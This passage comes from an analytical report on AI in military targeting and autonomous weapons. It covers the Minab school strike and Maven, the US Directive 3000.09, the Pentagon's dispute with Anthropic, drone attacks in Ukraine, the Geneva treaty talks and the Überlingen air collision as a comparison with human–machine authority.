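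CNN's account is hard to reconcile with this. If the prompts to re-verify were in Maven, staff were warned, and their mistake was ignoring the software rather than trusting it too much. Both accounts could be true if the prompts were in a different program, or if they concerned only the age of an entry while staff expected Maven to notice contradictions in its content. Different people may also have made different mistakes. The remedy depends on which mistake staff made, because telling them to trust the software less would help those who were waiting for an alert but might make those who ignored the prompts even quicker to dismiss them.

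Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Palantir's position therefore looks sound under its contracts, but weaker on what the company should have told its users. Palantir employs former senior officers, some of whom have high-level clearances and work at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. These employees were well placed to find out what the staff believed about Maven, including by asking them, though nobody has shown that they did find out.

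After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check could therefore be built fairly quickly. It is less certain that it would have saved the school, because software can't compare a target's label with a note in a system it can't read. It would have needed a recent photograph to compare with the label instead.

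The new functions also give staff a much better reason to expect Maven to catch bad data, which may make them less careful. Centcom could measure this risk by planting a few false entries in exercises, including some that the software would miss, and counting how many the staff find.

### The civilian harm teams

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification, and the Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month. The Biden administration then built up teams across the military to prevent such deaths. In late 2022 Congress directed the creation of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, where Bryant worked. The teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Commanders didn't have to consult them, but consulting them had become routine by the time of the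 Iran war.

Hegseth dismantled most of this. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts had shrunk a number of the teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed this on both the lack of staff and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations.

The cuts made it impractical to review every target, but the decision to exclude the team was enough by itself to remove this safeguard. If a basic review took 15 minutes (an invented figure), one person would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to review 1,000 targets, while ten people could finish in 25 hours. Even a full team would have reviewed nothing if nobody consulted it. The one remaining person could still have checked a short list, such as the oldest entries near towns, if asked.

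The officials aren't sure that a review would have raised questions about the site. There is a fair chance that it would have, because mapping the surroundings means looking at neighbouring buildings. The same complex contained a medical clinic, which new walls had separated from the other buildings in 2022. Even a reviewer who accepted the military label on the school would have had a reason to look closely at that corner of the compound. A reviewer who was still unsure could have proposed a night attack.

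A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality, but this overstates their role because earlier failures contributed. The record was out of date by about 2016, and the analyst's remarks did not get through in 2019, before the teams existed. The no-strike list was already old when Bryant worked on it. The cuts removed people who might have caught the mistake, and the leadership had evidently decided it could do without them.

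### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's target list. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the attack, though it isn't clear whether the school was one of them. Preparing a list of proposed targets had taken hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

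The longer a target list is, the more likely it is to contain a mistake, even if mistakes are rare. Suppose that one entry in 500 describes a civilian building as military. A force that attacks 20 targets from the list has about a 4 percent chance of hitting at least one such building, and a force that attacks 1,000 has about an 86 percent chance. To keep the risk the same, a force would have to check each entry far more carefully as the list grew, but Centcom was checking with fewer people and in less time.

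Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI targeting, told the Post that the biggest challenge is supplying a model with current, accurate data, and that checks have to keep up as the pace of a war increases.

But hurry explains only part of this. The entry had been wrong for about ten years, mostly in peacetime, and a basic check would not have delayed the war for long. At 15 minutes a target, 20 imagery analysts could have looked at a recent picture of all 1,000 sites in less than two working days. A proper investigation of each site would have taken much longer, but analysts could have recognised a playground without one. The deadline mattered mainly because it made officials willing to skip steps they had time for.

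### What changed between March and September

The first reports, in March, described a fairly simple error. The New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. An American official told the Post that the reason was probably an intelligence error about the location. The former official who expected the building to be on an old list also warned against concluding too quickly that Maven or generative AI was involved. Many readers took these reports to mean that people, rather than AI, were to blame.

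The officials who spoke in September still cited outdated data, but added the compressed schedule, the cuts and the over-reliance on AI. The two accounts are compatible, since the school was on the list because of old data and the other factors explain why nobody took it off. "Human error" was never a very useful label for the school's presence on the list, since the analyst in 2019 had got the answer right.

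The September account deserves more weight overall because its sources had worked on the investigation for months. But they were anonymous and could share only some of what they knew, and by then the strike was part of a political fight over Hegseth. Their finding about AI is the least supported part of the account. It is based on what "some" Centcom staff expected of Maven, and it isn't known how many staff that was or whether any of them handled the Minab file.

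### The UN finding and the American response

On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and that the United States had not met the law of war's requirement to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission considered this worse than negligence because the attackers acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object." It called for full compensation for the victims and an independent investigation, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

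The UN mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Planners can hit the point they aimed at and still be wrong about what is there, and the mission's case rests on recklessness. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* instead presents the conclusion as a finding of intent to strike a civilian target. According to Truthout, the mission's evidence of recklessness included a series of actions and statements by Trump and Hegseth that dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm.

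Such statements show the leaders' values, but they are weak evidence of what anyone knew about this building. The prompts would be much stronger evidence if CNN's sources are right, because they would show that officials knew the intelligence was old and went ahead. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. It is also unclear whose knowledge should count. The analyst who recognised the school had no known part in the attack, and whoever approved it may not have known of the analyst. A state can be responsible for a failure spread across several offices, but a criminal conviction would require a particular person to have known of the risk and taken it.

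The United States did not answer the mission's requests, and the Pentagon declined to comment on its report. A White House spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Trump first suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles, although Iran has no Tomahawks. In late June he was still saying "I don't think it was us," though some Pentagon personnel had known within hours of the strike that the US had fired them. In November the House voted 211 to 204 to block an attempt to impeach Hegseth on charges that included ignoring laws meant to reduce civilian casualties, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*.

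### Which change would have saved the school

A better operator at launch, with nothing else changed, would have made no difference, because a Tomahawk flies to coordinates that staff have given it and the launch crew had no view of the school. More time alone might not have helped either, because staff who believed that Maven was checking for stale entries could have spent an extra day on something else. A more sceptical targeteer would have helped only if that scepticism had led them to look at a new photograph.

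Enforcing the prompts would probably have worked. According to CNN, the platform already had them, so this would have been a small, realistic change. The platform could have locked each old entry until someone had looked at a recent picture or a named senior officer had signed a waiver. The officials who set the prompts aside might still have signed hundreds of waivers in an afternoon, although having to put their names to them might have made them hesitate.

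Getting the analyst's remarks into the target database in 2019 is the change most likely to have prevented the strike. A correction then would have marked the building as a school before Maven ranked anything, and it could have worked even with the same deadline, cuts and mistaken beliefs about the software. The office responsible for the entry would also have had years of peacetime to confirm it. The link between the two systems would not have been enough unless someone at that office had to accept or reject the correction.

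The lock on old entries may do more than corrections to protect another school, because a correction exists only if an analyst happened to look at the site. The Pentagon could act on the existing corrections now, without waiting for the report on Minab. It could search the separate system for remarks about sites still in the target database and send each one to the office responsible for the entry.

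## Weapons that attack without an operator's approval: the US directive and drones in Ukraine

By the official accounts, a person approved every target in Gaza and at Minab. An autonomous weapon attacks without that approval, so more depends on what people decide beforehand. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the United States has had a written policy on those decisions since November 2012, when Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version.

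### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. A drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds is therefore autonomous.

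The directive bans neither kind. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean a person must approve each attack. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States holds that the appropriate level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. A commander who sends the drone into the valley could exercise an appropriate level of judgment by knowing how it picks targets and having good reason to think any tanks there belong to the enemy.

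Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify the phrase when it revised the directive. The vagueness was probably deliberate. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy of the directive that the phrase had been central to the American position at the United Nations.

The directive's other requirements are easier to check. Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from the operator. The display has to show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. The Patriot officer who forgot about automatic mode in 2003 needed that information. The armed services have to certify that operators have trained on the weapon.

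The US directive requires most autonomous weapons to have approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before they enter service. If the military later substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, its targets or where it operates, the officials have to review it again. That rule could have helped in the invented town where white vans turned out to be taxis, if somebody had recognised the town as a substantially different place.

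The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. Patriot in automatic mode appears to qualify, at least against missiles. The exemption is reasonable because the directive still requires testing and training, and nobody has time to approve each interception. But it means that senior officials give less scrutiny to the kind of autonomous weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly pilots than they would give to a new kind.

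Another gap concerns weapons that can operate either autonomously or semi-autonomously. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons that can act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous weapons only because of policy. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if the military doesn't intend to use it autonomously. A commander needs approval to use it autonomously, but an order is the only thing preventing unapproved use.

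The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The drawback is that three senior officials can carefully review a few weapons, but not every database that supplies them with data.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. In 2019 it said no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and in 2023 it refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. Congress has since passed a section on notification of these waivers, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, so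 legislators should at least hear about them.

### Which version is in force

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo on AI in January 2026 "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement. The other evidence points to a smaller change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the January order as requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and as implying that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints, which would not in itself repeal them.

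American diplomats were still defending the phrase in Geneva in March. In June, the Associated Press described the 2023 directive as current, in a report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The January memo therefore seems to have left the requirement in place, although an order that stresses speed can make officials enforce a rule less strictly without changing its wording.

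The directive's wording came under more direct threat on 5 June, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum calls for controllable systems and accountable commanders, but never mentions human judgement over the use of force. A drone that attacks exactly where and when its commander ordered meets the chain-of-command requirement, even if it hits a bus that nobody saw.

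The 90 days ran out on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 text is the latest version known to be public. The lack of a newer public version is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

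The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates an action and a person monitors it, and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so this does not contradict what the doctrine says about future systems.

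Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was long enough to work out what a rewrite of the directive would do. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets, from causing attacks on American troops. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would restrict American bases or overflights. The 2023 text requires testing against an adaptive enemy, which is the right safeguard against such tricks but takes time.

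According to CSIS, the directive had no fixed revision schedule before June. An annual review suits software that changes every few months, but it also gives the leadership a regular chance to remove a requirement that has become inconvenient.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

While the Pentagon was reconsidering its own limits, it was also trying to remove a limit set by Anthropic, a supplier that had signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

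Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for weapons that attack without an operator's approval. The company also insisted that people should make the final decision to use force. The reliability argument gets weaker as models improve, and testers could in principle settle it for a given weapon, but the second argument doesn't depend on how well the model performs.

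The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to decide which lawful missions its software will support. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and Judge Gregory Katsas later wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter the model to block work that the Pentagon considered authorised. The June memorandum set a general policy to address this concern. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

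This is a good argument against a supplier that can switch off a system during a battle. It is weaker against a supplier that states its limits before signing, because the buyer can plan around them or go elsewhere. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent from Katsas's ruling. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justifies blacklisting.

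On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. The Pentagon soon signed an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI that allowed any lawful use. According to the Lieber Institute, that agreement referred to existing policy requirements for human control. The protection this gives depends on whether the agreement refers to the policy as it stood at signing or to each new version.

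Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depended on what the company did, not why. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work, though other agencies may still use it. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case by late October.

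Neither court decided whether the military should use AI in autonomous weapons. Under "any lawful use", the answer depends on the law of war, which does not specifically ban these weapons, and on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

| Written limit | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order to use a weapon only in semi-autonomous mode | The commander, with senior approval | The weapon can already work the other way |
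| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, on its own or on the president's orders | The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews |
| Term in a supplier's contract | The supplier and the Pentagon together | The Pentagon can change supplier |
| Act of Congress | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Hard to pass |
| Treaty | The states that joined it | States can stay out |

The Pentagon can't change a contract term alone, as it can the directive. But the term restricts the Pentagon only if it needs that supplier, and OpenAI's agreement showed that it had an alternative. A law would be harder to avoid, and Arms Control Today reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons.

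The directive is still worth having even though the department's leaders can rewrite it. It binds everyone below them, so an officer who wants to field a weapon quickly can't skip the tests. Because the text is public, outsiders can also see what a new version leaves out, which is harder to do with the unpublished targeting doctrine. The directive protects much less against the leaders themselves, who can change it if they are willing to take the criticism.

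### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In 2024 a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two Russian soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes this as probably the first time that autonomous drones killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

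If this account is right, people still decided in advance what the software should treat as a target, chose the area and the time, and launched the drones. They intended the soldiers' deaths, although nobody had picked out those particular men.

The most important decision was where to let the drone attack. If everyone in a field is an enemy fighter, a drone that attacks any person there can't hit a civilian. The commander's judgement therefore depends on accurate intelligence about who is in the field and on how long it stays accurate. A farmer who walked in ten minutes after the launch would be in as much danger as the fighters. The law protects a soldier who is trying to surrender, but he would be in the same danger unless the software could recognise the attempt.

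Under Directive 3000.09, an American version of these drones would have needed both senior reviews, because "anyone in this field" is a class of targets and not a particular group an operator has selected. The reviewers could have approved it, but only after verifying that the drones stayed inside the area and that their design and the plan for using them accounted for the risk to people who weren't targets.

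The evidence for the case is thin. The most specific claim comes from a drone maker, who has a commercial reason to make his drones sound effective. Accuracy is also hard to judge from two deaths and ten drones without knowing how many soldiers were in the field, how many drones hit anything, and whether any attacked the wrong target. A test on a field with only enemy soldiers in it couldn't have measured the most important error, which is attacking someone who isn't an enemy soldier.

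### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, drawing on a New York Times report, writes that the drone resembled a small model aeroplane and that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

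This case has better support than the Bakhmut case because investigators had physical evidence. Wreckage can show which chip a drone carried and that it had no working link to an operator. Without the program or its target images, investigators would find it harder to establish what the operators had set the software to look for.

Whether the drone was autonomous by the American definition depends on what its operators told it to find. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they chose a category of target, not a victim. If they told the drone to find any propane tanks in the city, it was autonomous. But if they chose the tanks at this particular station, they had selected the target themselves, and the drone was semi-autonomous even though it had no link to them. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab also flew to a place that people had chosen.

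| | Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | People chose a field | People chose at least the city, and perhaps the station |
| Type of target | Anyone in the area, by the drone maker's account | Propane tanks |
| Time and launch | People | People |
| Individual target | Software | Software, unless people had chosen the station |
| Chance to stop the attack after launch | Not clear | None, without a link |
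| Main evidence | Statement by a drone maker | Forensic analysis of the drone |

By this account, the three people died because the drone's navigation failed, not because its software mistook them for a target. A pilot with a live picture might have flown clear of the building, or noticed the people and turned away. But jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, which is a major reason to build drones that don't need the link. If a pilot had been flying this drone, they may realistically have had no live picture.

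A different choice before launch would have been much more likely to save them. A petrol station is normally a civilian object and becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If this one didn't meet that test, the attack would have been unlawful even if the drone had flown perfectly. If it did, the planners still had to consider who might be sheltering nearby when a propane tank exploded.

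A design rule could also have helped. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to break off if it can't complete the attack as intended. A drone that disarmed its warhead when it left its planned path would still have crashed, but with much less force. Russia isn't obliged to follow an American directive, and a designer might worry that jamming would disarm too many drones.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law can't deal with such deaths because it depends on finding a person who intended a particular attack. This is a serious obstacle to convicting a commander. But those who plan an attack already have to take precautions and verify the target, so launching a drone in a city may itself be a violation if they can't predict what it will hit. Proving what they knew would be hard, but prosecutors have the same difficulty with a bomb or a shell.

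### What automatic guidance does to pilots' skill

Neither attack shows how much a pilot's skill matters, because no pilot was flying. Kokhanovskyy's remark suggests that a crew needs little skill to launch such a swarm. The pilot of an ordinary attack drone has several jobs, including finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and steering through the last few seconds. Guidance software can take over the steering and leave the choice of target to the pilot, which can make the pilot's judgement more important.

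In an invented example, a veteran picks a proper target 95 percent of the time and a beginner 80 percent. Under jamming, the veteran hits what they aim at 30 percent of the time and the beginner 10 percent. Guidance raises both hit rates to 50 percent.

| Per 100 flights | Proper targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran, steering by hand | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| Beginner, steering by hand | 8 | 2 |
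| Veteran, with guidance | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Beginner, with guidance | 40 | 10 |

With guidance, the beginner hits nearly as many proper targets as the veteran, but four times as many wrong ones. A commander who counted only the proper targets would wrongly conclude that experience no longer mattered much. The beginner's poor judgement was harder to see before guidance, because poor steering made most of the badly chosen attacks miss.

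A force that adopts guidance should therefore use some of the training time it saves to teach operators to recognise targets, and should record hits on the wrong targets as well as the right ones. In a fully autonomous weapon, skill in recognising targets has to come from the engineers who train the software and the commander who chooses the area.

### The proposals in Geneva

The states that want a treaty have often asked for "meaningful human control" from a weapon's design to its use. Like "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase doesn't by itself establish whether an operator who chooses a field and a time has enough control. The United States objects that a strict reading would force operators to respond manually to fast-moving threats, and that adversaries would face no such limits. The first objection is sound if the standard requires approval of each attack, but most of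 the specific proposals don't require this.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes similar rules, which would ban unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people. These rules would affect the known cases differently.

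| Rule | Bakhmut drones | Zaporizhzhia drone | Patriot on automatic, against missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after senior review | Allowed, with senior review if autonomous | Allowed, apparently without senior review |
| Ban on targeting people, limits on the rest | Banned | Allowed within limits, unless too unpredictable | Allowed within limits |
| A person approves each target | Banned | Banned, unless people chose the station | Banned |

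A ban on targeting people would stop the attack that killed soldiers near Bakhmut, but wouldn't by itself stop the one that killed civilians, because that drone was searching for propane tanks. The limits on other weapons would need to be specific enough to keep such a drone out of a city, for example by restricting it to places without civilians. If the operators had chosen the station themselves, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the attack.

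Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts had already settled the elements of a possible agreement, but not whether it should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 states supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

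Russia obstructed tighter limits on autonomous weapons by dragging out the UN talks, according to The Guardian, as cited in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, although it has as much reason as any country to want such weapons.

The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. The mandate commits states to producing a text, which is progress after more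 than a decade of discussion, but those that opposed binding rules in November can do so again in 2028.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also finds a gap in the experts' draft. It covers human control before and during use, but once jamming cuts the link to a drone, only the decisions made before launch matter. The draft also gives no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. Detailed duties before launch, including a record of the area, time limit, type of target and latest check for civilians, would close much of the first gap. These duties would put into a treaty part of what Santoro wants armed forces to settle in advance, and investigators could compare the record with the wreckage.

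States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty among them could set a standard for their own forces and for the companies on their territory. But it would bind only the states that joined, and those probably would not include Russia, which launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia, or the United States, where the maker of the drone's chip is based.

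## Comparisons with airline cockpits and nuclear forces

Airlines and nuclear forces divided decisions among trained people, written procedures and machines long before armies used AI to find targets. Both have had to decide what people should do when a machine's output conflicts with something else they have been told, and how to tell whether those people are reliable.

### The collision over Überlingen

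On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were flying at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

Each aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects the radio signals of nearby aircraft. It first announces "traffic". If the danger continues, the computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute.

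| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb"; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction |
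| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a steeper climb in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The aircraft collided because each crew obeyed a different authority, and either instruction would have worked if both crews had followed the same source. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, more than the required separation. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, the gap would have been even larger.

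The Zurich controller had noticed the conflict at least a minute too late. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, and he was working at two desks on two radio frequencies. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him, but the lines were down. When the Tupolev began to descend, the Zurich controller thought he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft.

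Better staffing would have prevented the collision, and a working telephone might have prevented it too. The BFU also assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. He gave his instruction seven seconds before the TCAS advisory, and the crew had begun to follow it by the time the advisory came.

The software also had a weakness. It could reverse its advisories if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft descended at nearly the same altitude, so the software never reversed them. A later version of TCAS can reverse its advisories in that situation.

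### What each rulebook required

| Document in force in July 2002 | Guidance |
|---|---|
| International procedures for pilots | TCAS assists pilots, who keep their "best judgement and full authority" |
| International technical standards | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory |
| International training guidance from 1997 | If TCAS and the controller conflict, follow TCAS |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow its advisories |
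| Tupolev manual | The controller's instructions are among the most important means of avoiding a collision, but manoeuvring against an advisory is prohibited |
| Boeing operator's manual | Act on an advisory immediately, and never manoeuvre against it |

FlightGlobal's conclusion that both pilots had followed the standard procedures of their own countries is only partly right for the Tupolev. Its crew could find support in their manual for obeying the controller, but they broke another of its rules by descending against a "climb" advisory. The captain had about three seconds to choose between the two rules.

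After the collision, ICAO (2002), the UN agency for civil aviation, reminded governments that the 1997 guidance covered exactly this conflict. That guidance was the clearest instruction, but it was hard to find because it was in an attachment on training. The main procedures for pilots didn't mention the conflict.

Training didn't fill the gap. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in class and aboard a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator, and their airline said they had never met a real TCAS alert. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but without a controller contradicting the advisory. They didn't face that conflict during the flight either, because the controller never told them to climb or descend, so the accident doesn't show that they were the better crew.

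Rank may also have mattered. The copilot who twice drew attention to the "climb" sat behind the pilots and had no official role on that flight. The captain was an instructor and the airline's chief pilot. BFU thinks the copilot probably understood TCAS well but didn't speak forcefully enough to make the captain reconsider.

### The new rule, and how pilots follow it

There had been an earlier warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard nearly collided after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS. About 100 people were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) notes that the investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. Even in aviation, it took almost a year and a half to publish an explanation of a near miss.

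ICAO then wrote to governments in August 2002 and approved new procedures for use from 2003. Under its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, pilots must follow an advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre the opposite way. They may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and a stall or ground-proximity warning takes priority over it. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* reproduces similar European rules.

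ICAO's new text at least settles what a pilot should do in the situation that killed 71 people, though it keeps the clause about the pilot's best judgement, which looks like the old contradiction. Santoro's argument against last-minute overrides is strongest in this situation, because judgement can add little. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights, but on a dark night nobody could judge its height or path by eye. The BFU wrote that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

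Pilots don't always follow even a clear rule. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 advisories lasting at least eight seconds, taken from a year of European radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. They found that pilots responded incorrectly to a substantial number. Their article on the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, reports that pilots followed only 38 percent. According to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, 34 percent of the aircraft manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

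These figures probably make pilots look worse than they are. A pilot has five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs about three more to reach the required rate of climb. An aircraft that was already descending needs longer, so it can fail a check at eight seconds even if its pilot did everything correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method to allow for this. But even after 12 seconds, pilots were not flying almost a third of the advisories correctly, and slow acceleration can't explain most of those failures.

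The study didn't investigate the reasons. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and thought the advisory unnecessary. Correct responses did increase the distance between aircraft, so the rule is sound, and the remaining problem is getting pilots to follow it within seconds. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot, if it is on, fly the manoeuvre while the pilots watch.

### Airbus limits and Boeing overrides

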